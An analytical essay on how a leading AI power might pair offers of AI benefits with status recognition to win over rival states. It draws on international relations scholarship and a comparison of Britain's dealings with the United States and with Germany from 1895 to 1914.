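# Status accommodation: making offers of AI benefits acceptable to rival powers

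## What status is, and why a rival might refuse a profitable AI offer

In status accommodation, an established or leading power deliberately grants recognition, rights or roles to a rising or rival one. Governments do this through seats in international bodies, state visits, joint institutions and careful wording. Scholars of international relations have studied it mainly as a way for great powers to make room for newcomers without a war, but it also applies to deals over advanced artificial intelligence. A state that leads in AI may offer a rival money, access to its models or safety technology in return for restraint, such as halting a dangerous line of development or accepting shared rules. The rival might end up richer and safer by accepting, but its government may still refuse because accepting would present it to the world as the junior party.

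Paul, Larson and Wohlforth point out in *Status in World Politics* (2014) that most theories of rising and declining powers assume that states care about prosperity and basic security. If states cared about nothing else, they would have little reason to refuse a profitable AI offer, and none would give up large gains from cooperation over "some squabble about the shape of the table". The three scholars suspect that governments sometimes would. If they are right, the leader (the state ahead in AI that makes the offer) can give its rival (the competing power that receives it) status as well as money and technology. Whether that would change the rival's answer depends on what status is and on whether status was behind the refusal.

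### Status, recognition and the offer

Paul and colleagues define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", among them wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic weight. Status is a state's rank, or its membership in a valued group, as other states acknowledge it. A government can build a fleet or a data centre alone, but it cannot give itself status, because status consists in what others believe and how they defer. After the Second World War, France and the Chinese government that later withdrew to Taiwan took permanent, veto-holding seats on the United Nations Security Council. They held that rank because the existing great powers treated them as great powers, not because their material strength had earned it.

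Recognition is an act by which other states acknowledge the status a state claims. It usually takes a visible form, which the same authors call a status marker, such as a permanent Security Council seat, the leadership of an international organisation, a summit or a state visit. Their example of accommodation through such markers is President Nixon's 1972 meeting with Mao Zedong in Beijing. It signalled that the United States now counted China as one of three powers that mattered strategically, alongside itself and the Soviet Union. Some scholars doubt that a single government can grant status, because many others must also believe that the state has it.

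Status is partly what economists call a positional good, meaning that its value to the holder falls as more others hold it. If every state were a great power, the label would no longer distinguish any of them. But how far one state's gain is another's loss depends on the kind of status. The group of great powers can admit a new member without expelling an old one, whereas only one state can be first. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, argue that the standard definition of status hides this contradiction between membership and standing. A state that leads in AI can treat a rival as a fellow great power in AI and remain ahead, but it cannot grant the rival's claim to be number one without giving up its own.

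In *Conceptual Foundations* (2022), the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee instead defines status as a role that carries symbolic equality with the states at the top, and says governments value it for its own sake. On this view, a rival could be content to stay behind in models and chips as long as the leader treated it as an equal.

As for what the leader puts on the table, the fullest account comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use "benefit sharing" for efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They sort these efforts by what changes hands:

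- the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people;
- access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces or open models;
- a share of the money, through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund.

In this report, an AI benefit offer is a proposal to give another state money, AI access, technology or a governing role, usually in return for restraint or shared rules. Dennis and colleagues mostly discuss low- and middle-income countries, which may receive benefits late or not at all, and discuss rivals only briefly. They suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might consider restricted and conditional sharing with competitor states, to reassure them that their fundamental economic and security interests would survive. They expect this to be harder than sharing with anyone else, for both political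 and security reasons. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all left China and Russia off the lists of countries where people could use their main models, so those governments may see an offer of access more as the partial lifting of a ban than as generosity.

### Four reasons to say no

A rival may turn down a profitable offer because the leader would profit more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. A state worries about the gap between itself and a competitor because the competitor can later turn a wider gap into military or bargaining strength. AI raises this concern because, as Dennis and colleagues note, leaders in both Washington and Beijing have called world leadership in AI a national priority. The leader can't simply solve the problem by handing over more technology. In some models of AI competition, narrowing the gap gives the lagging state a better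 chance of winning, and so draws it into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

Loss of autonomy is a separate reason to refuse. Offers come with conditions, and the report gives two that would restrict a recipient significantly: a ban on developing competing models, and a duty to use only the provider's cloud computing. It cites a precedent from climate policy, where technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol often carried intellectual property clauses that kept recipients from adapting what they received. A country with no AI industry might lose little by accepting such terms, but a rival with its own laboratories would be giving up some of its existing freedom to develop AI.

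A rival may also refuse because it distrusts the leader, which could stop paying, or cut off access once the rival has come to depend on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a sudden withdrawal could leave a recipient more vulnerable than if it had never joined. The danger is greater if the rival has cut back its own research, because a research programme takes years to rebuild and the leader can revoke access quickly.

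An offer of AI benefits casts one state as the giver and the other as the receiver, and these roles affect status. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and they liken the practice to foreign aid as a form of soft-power rivalry. They have poorer countries in mind, but the concern applies more strongly to a power that claims equality with the giver. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, China presents itself as a source of AI benefits, making shared benefits one of three fundamental principles and promising infrastructure and services to developing countries. A government that has told other states it is a donor would find it awkward for them to see it as a recipient.

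In practice these motives mix, and diplomats have good reason to disguise one as another. One way to tell them apart is to ask which change to the offer would lead the rival to accept it. A rival worried about relative gains should accept the same benefit if the leader took less for itself. A rival worried about autonomy should accept if the leader dropped its conditions. A rival that distrusts the leader should accept if the goods arrived in advance or a third party held them. Only where status is the obstacle should the rival accept identical terms because the offer has a different name or signature page, or comes from a body the rival helped found.

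Recognition therefore directly answers only the status objection, because it changes only what other states acknowledge. It does not move chips from one country to the other, remove any conditions from the offer, or commit the leader to anything in the future. Some acts of recognition also have other effects. For example, a seat with a real vote gives the rival some control over the rules, which restores some autonomy, and lets it observe the leader's conduct, which may reduce distrust. But those effects come from the control and the information, and would occur even if the rival did not care about status.

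### What there is to accommodate

T. V. Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, distinguishes ideological, territorial, economic and institutional accommodation in *Global Peaceful Change and Accommodation of Rising Powers* (2017). In ideological accommodation, established and rising powers agree on the core norms of the international order. In territorial accommodation, they agree on who controls which territory, including spheres of influence. In economic and institutional accommodation, established powers give rising powers a place and a voice in the order's markets and governing bodies.

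A power can be accommodated in some respects and not in others. Paul's *The accommodation of rising powers in world politics* (2016) treats the postwar Soviet Union as a case of partial accommodation. The United States and its allies gave it an institutional place but limited economic ties, and it never joined the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund. The two sides fought a cold war throughout, so an institutional place does not guarantee friendship, and Paul does not think it should have to. Accommodation in his sense is compatible with competition, so long as hostility falls substantially and the newcomer is content with its share. He ranks symbolic accommodation, which consists of limited gestures that may or may not lead to more, below partial accommodation.

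An offer of AI benefits is economic accommodation, and it also becomes institutional accommodation if the leader adds a governing role. It need not involve territorial concessions, and this is an advantage because smaller states tend to suffer when great powers settle spheres of influence. Paul's example is the South China Sea, where yielding to China's claims would harm the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. Ideology is harder to keep out. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI governance efforts involving the United States often invoke democratic values, while the Chinese Communist Party puts national sovereignty and social stability first. If a rival must endorse democratic values to get a governing role, accepting that role would mean changing its professed ideology.

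Paul also distinguishes accommodation from appeasement, which usually arises when the state making demands does not stop where it is supposed to. The distinction is sound but much easier to apply in hindsight, because a leader deciding whether to grant a rival a larger role does not know what the rival will ask for next.

### How states react to a low place

Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko base their account on social identity theory from psychology, which holds that people want their groups to compare well with others. Their *Quest for Status* (2019), a history of Chinese and Russian foreign policy, describes three strategies available to a state unhappy with its standing. In social mobility, the state imitates higher-status states in the hope that they will admit it to their group. In social competition, it tries to equal or beat them. In social creativity, it seeks esteem on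 other grounds, by recasting a supposed weakness as a strength or by excelling at something else.

Larson and Shevchenko's *Prestige Matters* (2010) describes all three strategies in Chinese and Russian policy after the Cold War. In their account, the Clinton administration would let the two countries into prestigious bodies only if they moved toward liberal democracy and free markets. Both reformed, remained outside, and turned to competition, with little success. Chinese missile tests in the Taiwan Strait frightened the region, and Russia found no partners for an alliance against the United States. Both then tried creativity. China sponsored talks on North Korea's nuclear programme and joined or promoted new regional groupings. After the attacks of September 2001, Russia presented itself as America's equal partner against terrorism, shared intelligence and tolerated American bases in Central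 Asia.

The partnership did not last. Larson and Shevchenko blame Washington's unwillingness to treat Moscow as a partner, let alone an equal. Washington kept a Cold War trade restriction and invaded Iraq, a former Soviet client, without consulting Russia. They credit President Obama's more respectful policy with winning Russian help over Iran and Afghanistan. Their reading is plausible, but the same events also fit an account in which Russia was reacting to bases and alliances near its borders and cared little about its rank. The brief dates from 2010, and four years later Russia was challenging Ukraine's territory, so either Obama's policy did not show enough respect or status was never Russia's main concern. More generally, the theory allows three responses, so it can fit almost any behaviour unless it specifies beforehand which one to expect. Larson and Shevchenko partly answer this by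 saying that states turn to creativity once the ranking looks too secure to overturn.

The typology at least gives an AI leader more outcomes to consider if a rival refuses its offer. The rival might race, but it might also found its own AI organisation and invite others to join. Any estimate of the rival's outside option, meaning what it can get by refusing, should include that possibility.

Mukherjee tries to supply the missing prediction by looking at the institution. In Mukherjee's *Ascending Order* (2022) rising powers judge the bodies at the core of an international order by two tests. Openness is the ease with which a newcomer can reach the leadership. Procedural fairness is the degree to which the body consults those affected and treats them without bias. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he contrasts the Security Council, which is closed to new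 permanent members with vetoes, with the International Monetary Fund, whose rules make room for new leaders by tying votes to economic weight. The two tests yield four strategies:

| | Fair procedures | Unfair procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Open leadership** | Cooperate | Reframe the decision-making rules |
| **Closed leadership** | Expand the membership of the leading group | Challenge the institution |

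According to *Rising powers and their desire for status*, the London School of Economics' summary of the theory, a state seeking to join a powerful club may make concessions against its material interests, provided the members treat it as an equal and leave the leadership within its reach. If that holds, recognition could lead a rival to accept an AI offer that it would reject on material grounds alone.

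Oates (2023), reviewing *Ascending Order*, finds the case studies convincing but notes that in each of them the rising power also objected to principles it saw as unjust, such as racial discrimination. Such a state may want a fairer order as well as a better place in the existing one, in which case a seat alone would not satisfy it. A more critical review faults the book's model for treating each state as a single rational actor that responds predictably to an institution's openness and fairness, and questions whether the model can account for the history in the book's own chapters. The single-actor assumption matters for AI agreements because the officials who negotiate one and the public that has to accept it may want different kinds of recognition.

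### Four tools, and how each can be hollow

A leader that wants to add recognition to an AI offer has broadly four ways of doing it, and each has drawbacks. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* treats accommodation as a signal that a state has a valid claim to rights reserved for states of a certain rank. It gives three kinds of reasons why established powers refuse to send that signal: they are anxious about their own position, the claimed right conflicts with another interest, or they fear for the ideas that support order abroad and at home. All three would apply to a government asked to share control over its most valuable technology.

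Governing seats are the most substantial of the four. The leader gives the rival a place on the body that sets safety rules or distributes benefits, and gives up some control by doing so. It can lose a vote or have to wait out a deadlock the rival causes. How much control it gives up depends on the voting rules. Suppose votes are weighted, and the leader has 60 per cent, the rival 25 and everyone else 15. Under a simple majority, the leader decides every vote and the rival's seat gives it no power over the outcome. If the threshold is 80 per cent, nothing passes without the rival, even though its share is the same. A seat can also carry little power because the real decisions happen elsewhere, for instance inside the leader's own security agencies.

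Joint institutions go further in recognising a rival's status, because the rival is a founder rather than a late entrant. Larson and Shevchenko favour them for China and Russia because, they argue, powers that want to keep a distinct identity will not fit into clubs built on Western values. They propose a joint working group on energy security and a consortium for development in Central Asia. A joint AI institution would require shared facilities and staff, slow down decisions, and carry some risk of leaking sensitive knowledge. Joint institutions typically fail because they have a charter but no work, or because the stronger member acts alone on important matters, as the United States did over Iraq.

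The tool that requires the least sacrifice from the leader is face-saving framing, which means wording or procedure that lets a government accept terms without appearing to submit. The leader might bind itself to the same inspections it asks of the rival, or let the rival announce its restraint as a national decision made for its own reasons. Larson and Shevchenko reason similarly about China's currency. They thought Beijing was more likely to revalue it out of self-interest than in response to humiliating demands from Congress or the International Monetary Fund. Framing requires the leader to give up a public victory, and loose wording can leave the two sides with different ideas of what they agreed. It can also be undone if one of the leader's ministers boasts in a speech that the rival gave in.

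Shared credit means publicly naming the rival as a co-author of the result, in joint statements, joint scientific papers or a treaty named after one of its cities. Because prestige is partly relative, the leader gives up something when it stops claiming to have achieved the result alone, and critics at home may ask why it is praising a competitor. The credit is worth little unless the rival made a real contribution, such as a safety method or test results that the leader lacked, so the leader has to let the rival into the work early enough to make one.

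A grant of status is easy to doubt when the leader gives up little by making it. If the leader already calls forty countries "strategic AI partners", the next one has little reason to value the title.

### When recognition tips the decision

A small calculation shows how these pieces fit together. It is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers in arbitrary units. The rival accepts if

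*B + S − A − w(G − B) > O*

where *B* is its material benefit, *S* the status it gains, *A* the autonomy it loses, *G* the leader's gain and *O* its outside option. The weight *w* measures how much the rival minds each unit by which the leader gains more than it does.

Suppose an offer gives the rival a benefit of 10 and the leader a gain of 30. The rival puts a weight of 0.3 on the gap between them, values the autonomy it would lose at 3, and can get 4 by refusing. The gap is 20, so it lowers the offer's value to the rival by 6. Without any status, the offer is worth 10 − 3 − 6 = 1, and the rival would refuse it despite the 10 units of goods. Adding recognition worth more than 3 would lead the rival to accept. If accepting the plain offer also humiliated the rival, lowering its value by another 2, the recognition would have to be worth more than 5.

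Now let the weight vary and keep everything else fixed.

| Weight on the gap | Offer's worth without status | Status needed for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | none |
| 0.3 | 1 | more than 3 |
| 0.5 | −3 | more than 7 |
| 0.65 | −6 | more than 10 |
| 1.0 | −13 | more than 17 |

Nobody knows how much recognition is worth to a government in these units. Suppose, generously, that seats, ceremonies and shared credit could together be worth up to 10 to the rival, as much as the goods themselves. Then recognition can make the offer acceptable only if the weight is below 0.65. The weight is likely to be above that for a rival that sees AI mainly as a contest for military advantage, and may be well below it for one that sees AI mainly as a source of growth and prestige.

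Distrust has a similar effect, and a guarantee of delivery would do more to counter it than a summit. If the rival sees only a 60 per cent chance that the leader will deliver, its expected benefit drops from 10 to 6 and the expected gap widens to 24. Even at the original weight of 0.3, the offer is then worth −4.2, and the status needed rises from 3 to 8.2.

Dividing the gains differently can make an offer acceptable when recognition can't. At a weight of 1.0, the leader could hand over 6 units of its own gain instead of providing 17 units of status. The rival would then receive 16 and the leader 24, and the offer would be worth 16 − 3 − 8 = 5 to the rival, enough to beat refusal without any recognition. The leader would still come out ahead if it could pay in money. If it had to transfer chips or model weights instead, it would again face the danger that a smaller gap encourages the rival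 to race.

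## Britain's treatment of the United States and of Germany, 1895–1914

In the two decades before the First World War, Britain had the largest empire and navy in the world, but two industrial powers, the United States and Germany, were catching up. Both built battle fleets, took colonies and asked for a say in matters that Britain was used to deciding without them. Britain repeatedly gave way to the Americans and by about 1905 had more or less stopped planning to fight them, but it went to war with Germany in 1914.

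Scholars who think status matters like this pair of cases because the established power and the period are the same in both. But the two rising powers also differed in location, aims and language, so it is hard to isolate the effect of status.

### Venezuela, 1895–1899

Venezuela and British Guiana (now Guyana) had disputed their border for half a century when Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, intervened in July 1895. He invoked the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of 1823 against European expansion in the Americas, and demanded that Britain accept arbitration. He wrote that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent". Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, took four months to reply, in two despatches. In one he denied that the doctrine bound Britain. In the other, *Lord Salisbury to Sir Julian Pauncefote*, he tried to correct Olney's account of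 the border. President Cleveland responded in December by asking Congress to fund an American commission to determine the border, and said the United States would have a duty to resist British encroachment beyond it.

In *How Enemies Become Friends*, a 2010 Carnegie Council talk on his book, the Georgetown political scientist Charles Kupchan said that the cabinet asked the Admiralty about a war with the United States, and the Admiralty answered that it did not have the ships. Britain was also having trouble with Germany. In January 1896 the Kaiser sent a telegram congratulating President Kruger of the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa, on defeating a British raiding party. *American Foreign Policy in Growth and Action* lists the telegram as one reason Britain became more conciliatory. Salisbury then sent Washington a note that, according to *Venezuela Boundary Dispute*, accepted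 the broad reading of the Monroe Doctrine he had rejected weeks before.

Olney therefore got most of the standing he had demanded. Britain worked out the terms of arbitration mainly with Washington, although the border was Venezuela's. According to Teaching American History's *The Olney Corollary*, by agreeing to arbitrate at all, Britain seemed to accept the United States as an arbiter in the region.

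Britain gave up very little land. On 3 October 1899 in Paris, a tribunal of two British judges, two American judges and a Russian president, Friedrich Martens, delivered a unanimous award without giving reasons. Britain received almost 90 per cent of the territory it disputed with Venezuela. Venezuela received Barima Point, which secured its control of the mouth of the Orinoco. The Spectator wrote that week that the award substantially favoured the British contention. According to a cable in a New Zealand newspaper, archived in Papers Past, Venezuela had received less than Britain had ever offered it, and Britain had kept all the goldfields. If that is right, Britain did better by yielding to the American demand than it would have by settling with Venezuela directly.

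The award mostly followed the Schomburgk Line, named after the surveyor who marked it out around 1840. Global Americans (2024) points out that the official version of the line, which Britain kept secret until 1886, lay farther west than the unofficial one, so the award was less of a return to an old compromise than it may appear. Cleveland remarked that the line had moved "in some mysterious way". Britain lost the more extravagant claims it had since made beyond the line. But the arbitration treaty gave title to land occupied for fifty years, so Salisbury's concession of the principle did not put at risk the settled parts of the colony, which mattered most to Britain.

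Venezuela, which had expected to win, bore the loss. Guyana (2018), in its application to the International Court of Justice, notes that the treaty called the award "a full, perfect, and final settlement" and that a joint commission had marked out the border by 1904. Venezuela reopened the question in the 1960s, relying on a memorandum by Severo Mallet-Prevost, a junior member of its legal team in 1899, who alleged a deal between Martens and the British judges. *1899 Arbitral Award upholds principles of peace, justice*, from the Guyana High Commission in South Africa, calls the allegation unproven, though Guyana has a stake in the dispute. The court finished its hearings in May 2026, and the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana reaffirms confidence in International Court of Justice* (2026) reported that a ruling was likely early in the new year. In November, Venezuela's acting president repeated that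 the country would not accept the court's authority, as Silva reported in *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026).

### Cuba, the canal and Alaska

When the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in 1898, most governments in continental Europe sympathised with Spain. Britain declared itself neutral and declined to mediate on Spain's behalf. But it was less consistently pro-American than later accounts suggested. In April the British ambassador in Washington had gathered his European colleagues to draft a protest against American intervention, though the government in London refused to support the protest. In May the colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, publicly called for an Anglo-Saxon alliance. Kupchan says Britain was the only country to support the Americans as they drove Spain from Cuba and took the Philippines and Guam.

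That support was valuable to the United States, a new colonial power whose conquests other governments resented, and Britain gave up nothing it owned to provide it. Britain also had its own reasons to prefer American rule in the Philippines to German rule.

A canal across Central America was a more serious matter. Under a treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could fortify one or control it alone. During the war, a battleship on the Pacific coast had to sail round South America to reach Cuba, which made clear to Americans why they wanted a canal of their own. John Hay, the secretary of state, and Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador, signed a new treaty in 1900 that would have let the United States build a canal but not fortify it. The Senate insisted on changes, and Britain rejected them. The second Hay–Pauncefote treaty, of November 1901, left out the ban on fortification,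 so the United States could build, run and defend the canal alone.

Here Britain gave up equal standing and a legal right. The right had military value because the canal would let the American fleet move quickly between two oceans. Britain kept the requirement that the canal be open to ships of all nations on equal terms, which mattered because Britain had the largest merchant fleet. Congress nevertheless exempted American coastal shipping from the tolls in 1912. Britain protested, and President Wilson persuaded Congress to repeal the exemption in 1914.

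British negotiators had at first tied the canal to a settlement of the Alaska boundary that would suit Canada, whose foreign relations London still conducted. They dropped the connection in 1900, and Canada lost its best bargaining chip. The dispute was over the strip of coast running south from Alaska, where Canada claimed the heads of some deep inlets that had become valuable as routes to the Klondike goldfields. In 1903 the two sides agreed on a tribunal of six "impartial jurists of repute", three from each side, with no neutral umpire. President Theodore Roosevelt's three appointees were his own secretary of war, a former senator from the state of Washington, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had already publicly dismissed Canada's case. Roosevelt also privately told London that if the tribunal failed, he would have the United States draw the line itself.

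Britain appointed two Canadians and Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice of England, who voted with the Americans. The tribunal voted four to two to give the United States an unbroken strip of coast and every inlet in dispute. The two Canadians refused to sign. Canadian newspapers and politicians accused Britain of sacrificing their country's interests for American friendship, and Canada's prime minister, Wilfrid Laurier, told parliament that the country needed the power to make its own treaties.

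The American claim was strong in law, and Canada might well have lost even before a neutral tribunal, but it never got one. Alverstone also helped to divide four small islands between the two sides after first thinking that all of them belonged to Canada, which looked to Canadians more like a bargain than a judgment. The judicial form let Roosevelt avoid submitting to an outsider and let the British government present a concession as a legal finding. The loss of land and access to the sea fell on Canada.

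Britain's largest concession was to give up local naval supremacy by withdrawing ships from American waters. The Admiralty thinned its squadrons there, most sharply after Admiral John Fisher became First Sea Lord in 1904 and began concentrating the fleet closer to home. It gave up its dockyards at Halifax and Esquimalt, on Canada's two coasts, and the last British regulars left Canada in 1906. From then on, Canada and the British West Indies depended largely on American goodwill. The government publicized this concession the least, whereas in its most public gesture, in 1898, it gave up almost nothing. Kupchan says the cabinet kept the withdrawal quiet because the public and Parliament would have been furious to learn that the Royal Navy was leaving the western Atlantic.

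### Germany's fleet

In December 1897 Bernhard von Bülow, Germany's foreign secretary, told the Reichstag that Germany did not want to put anyone in the shade but demanded its own "place in the sun". Germany was already a great power with a seat at every major European conference, but Bülow wanted it to have the status of a world power, equal to Britain.

The historian Dirk Bönker explains in *The Making of a Naval Race* (1914-1918-online) that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz's navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began the buildup of a fleet with two capital ships for every three of Britain's. That ratio would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and Tirpitz reasoned that Britain would sooner accept Germany as an equal empire than risk such a war. The fleet was therefore both a sign of Germany's rank and a way to force Britain to acknowledge it.

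Germany's naval programme did not achieve its aim. British planners noticed it early, but until well after 1906 they worried more about France and Russia. A 1908 German law provided for four new capital ships a year, and in 1909 a public scare in Britain led to a huge British building programme. By 1914 Britain had 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers afloat or under construction, against Germany's 26. Tirpitz would have needed 30 to reach two-thirds of the British total. In Bönker's view, the race was over almost as soon as it began, though the German navy's leaders would not admit it.

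### Haldane in Berlin, 1912

Both governments had reasons to end the naval race. The British Liberals wanted money for social programmes, and the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had come to see Tirpitz's ships as the main obstacle to an understanding with Britain. Two businessmen, the financier Ernest Cassel and the shipowner Albert Ballin, carried messages between the capitals. In late January 1912, Cassel brought a British memorandum with three points to Berlin.

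In the first, Britain asked Germany to recognise British naval superiority as essential, not to increase its current naval programme, and if possible to slow and reduce it. In return, Britain offered to help Germany acquire colonies and suggested that each side promise not to join in aggressive plans against the other. The offer was fairly generous but opened awkwardly, because Germany would first have had to acknowledge its lower rank in naval power, the measure by which it had chosen to claim equality.

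The British war secretary, Richard Haldane, reached Berlin on 8 February, officially to look into university matters. Bethmann Hollweg proposed that each country stay neutral if the other went to war. Haldane refused, because Britain could not stand by while Germany destroyed France as a great power. The next day he met the Kaiser and Tirpitz, who offered little more than a delay of the first of his extra ships from 1912 to 1913. Winston Churchill, the minister for the navy, told an audience in Glasgow the same day that a navy was a necessity for Britain but more of a luxury for Germany, and the German press took offence at the word "luxury".

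Haldane went home with a copy of Germany's new navy bill. Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, records that the bill was much more expansionist than the Admiralty had expected and came as a real shock. In March the British cabinet agreed on a formula by which neither country would make or join an unprovoked attack on the other. Langhorne calls this formula the closest Britain would come to neutrality and a very real concession. Bethmann Hollweg rejected it on 18 March as "worthless to our purpose".

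| | What Britain wanted | What Germany wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets | Acceptance of British superiority, and no new German increase | Its new navy bill, with some delay to the extra ships | Germany published the bill and Britain built more |
| A European war | A mutual promise against unprovoked attack | A British promise of neutrality | No agreement |
| Colonies | German naval restraint in return for British help | British help as part of a wider political agreement | Separate talks, which went on to 1914 |

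Historians divide the blame differently. Bönker thinks such talks never had a chance, because neither side would accept an agreement to its disadvantage and Tirpitz could in effect veto any deal. Langhorne holds that Germany wanted only unconditional neutrality, which no British cabinet could give. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* is harder on Britain. It stresses that Bethmann Hollweg replaced his demand for absolute neutrality with a pledge that depended on who had started the war, and that Britain still refused.

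His retreat was smaller than it sounds. According to a semi-official German newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, Germany's first formula called for "at least a benevolent neutrality" if either country went to war. Under the softer version, the duty to stay neutral would depend on which side was the aggressor, and governments seldom agree about that. If Russia mobilised first in a quarrel over the Balkans, Germany could claim self-defence, and Britain would have promised to stand aside while a German army marched on Paris.

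The dispute over ships alone looks easier to settle. In March 1912 Churchill spoke of sixteen British capital ships to ten German ones, so long as Germany kept to its existing naval law. Applied to the 45 ships Britain had by 1914, that ratio gives Germany 28, two fewer than Tirpitz's ratio would have given it. The dispute over neutrality explains the failure much better than this small difference does, and that dispute was more about who would control Europe than about how Britain addressed Germany.

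### Colonies and a railway

Britain and Germany got on somewhat better once they stopped trying to settle the naval question. In August 1913 their negotiators initialled an agreement dividing Portugal's African colonies into British and German spheres of interest, in case Portugal had to give them up. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, would sign only if the two governments published it alongside Britain's earlier pledge to protect those colonies. The German government objected to how that would look, and the agreement was never signed.

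In June 1914 Britain and Germany initialled another agreement, on the railway that a German company was building across Ottoman territory towards Baghdad. Britain dropped its opposition to the railway, and Germany agreed not to extend the line from Basra to the Persian Gulf without British consent. War began before either agreement took effect.

Some Germans wanted this sort of relationship. Richard von Kühlmann, of the German embassy in London, thought Germany should gain colonies in Central Africa as Britain's junior partner and in close coordination with it, so even within the German government not everyone insisted on equality. Bethmann Hollweg valued the colonial talks mainly as a way to get the political agreement he had failed to secure in 1912. Britain was by now recognising Germany as a partner in dividing up other people's territory, much as it had recognised the United States in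 1898, and was adding material gains. These agreements did not address France or Russia, so they left the quarrel that mattered in 1914 unresolved. They were also only weeks or months old by then, and we cannot know what effect they might have had over ten years.

### Two theories of the difference

Michelle Murray, a political scientist at Bard College, attributes the difference to recognition. She argues in the Carnegie Council's *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations, with Michelle Murray* (2019) that a rising power wants others to see it as a world power but cannot be sure that they will. To ease that anxiety, it acquires what world powers have, such as battleships around 1900, and claims a sphere of influence. These acts alarm the established powers. If they recognise the newcomer, they treat its strength as legitimate and let it rise. If they withhold recognition,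 they see the same strength as a threat and arm against it, which makes the newcomer more insecure.

Murray argues that whether a power is "revisionist", meaning out to overturn the existing order, is "in the eye of the beholder", a phrase that Spoolstra (2020), in *The Struggle for Recognition in International Relations*, quotes from one of her lectures. Her best evidence is how badly the United States behaved. She cites an estimate that it took seven or eight times as much territory as Germany in these years. She thinks Britain tolerated this because diplomats on both sides, from the Venezuela crisis onwards, presented the two countries as members of one Anglo-Saxon community. Once they were on the same side, they could negotiate over questions that had looked all-or-nothing.

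Kupchan puts the shared identity at the end of the process instead of near the beginning. His book covers twenty cases from the thirteenth century onwards, and he finds the same sequence in those that succeeded:

1. A state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them.
2. The other side responds, and the two test each other with further acts of restraint.
3. Contacts spread from diplomats to traders, investors and the general public.
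4. Both societies begin to tell a story in which they belong together.

In the Anglo-American case, the sequence began with Salisbury's retreat in 1896, continued with bargaining over fisheries, Alaska and the canal, and ended with newspapers describing the two peoples as cousins and Anglo-Saxon brethren. By 1902 or 1903 Roosevelt was likening a war with Britain to a civil war. Kupchan also notes that the two governments began with disputes far from their vital interests and left the canal and the Alaska border until they trusted each other more.

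The second stage fits the facts least well. Britain made most of the concessions, and American ones of comparable size are hard to find. Washington took a friendly view of Britain during the Boer War, and it repealed the canal toll exemption for its own coastal shipping thirteen years after promising equal treatment. Roosevelt showed little restraint in 1903. The rapprochement may have worked because Britain could live with an unequal exchange, rather than because the concessions were reciprocal.

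The new story also did not end the rivalry. Less than a year after the First World War, senior Americans were again discussing the British Empire as a dangerous competitor, and their reasoning later became the basis for a secret plan for war against it.

Three scholars reviewed Kupchan's book in a symposium (Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*). Stacie Goddard of Wellesley College made the objection most relevant to recognition. She argued that, by Kupchan's own account, Britain gave way because it was overstretched and could not hold the Western Hemisphere. Talk of Anglo-Saxon bonds may have helped sell the retreat to the British public, but it seemed to her incidental to the decision. Seva Gunitsky of the University of Toronto saw a tension in the opening step, because the conceding state must be weak enough to need a friend but strong enough that its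 concession does not look like surrender. He also asked how many unilateral concessions had led to war, since Kupchan's failures are all cases where peacemaking at least got started.

The order of events supports Goddard. The cabinet conceded after hearing that it lacked ships, and it hid its naval withdrawal because the public did not yet think of Americans as family. The story of kinship had not yet persuaded the public, so it can hardly be why the cabinet acted. It may well have mattered later, when ministers needed Parliament to accept the canal treaty and Canada's losses. In that case, it partly saved Britain's own face, because the government could describe its retreat as making room for a relative.

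### What strategy explains, and what it leaves

Distance explains much of the contrast without reference to status. By 1908 the American and German battle fleets were roughly the same size, but the German fleet lay across the North Sea from the British coast. If it won one major battle, it could cut off the food imports Britain depended on. The American fleet could threaten Canada and the West Indies, which Britain could no longer defend against the United States. Britain was conceding to the Americans what it was likely to lose, whereas accepting naval equality with Germany would have risked its survival.

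Britain's relationships with the two countries were also connected. Mitrovich's *The Fateful Triangle* treats Britain, the United States and eventually Germany as competitors in a single struggle for supremacy, and each quarrel Britain settled with Washington freed ships for use elsewhere. If Britain befriended the United States partly to resist Germany, comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of recognition. But Britain made its main concessions to the United States from 1896 to 1903, when its naval planners still thought chiefly about France and Russia. The German fleet helps explain why the friendship lasted, and why Fisher kept his ships at home, better than it explains why Salisbury backed down.

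Shared language and ideas of race are the hardest factors to weigh, because they are both part of Murray's theory and a competing explanation. Goldstein, in *Origins of the Anglo-American Special Relationship, 1880-1914*, describes a friendship that was strongest among the most politically influential people, and quotes an earlier analyst who could hardly separate it from feelings about the Anglo-Saxon "race", the Anglican church and the common law. Murray accepts that these bonds were older than the friendship, but says that politicians had to put them to use. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why they did so when they did, for which British overstretch is a good explanation.

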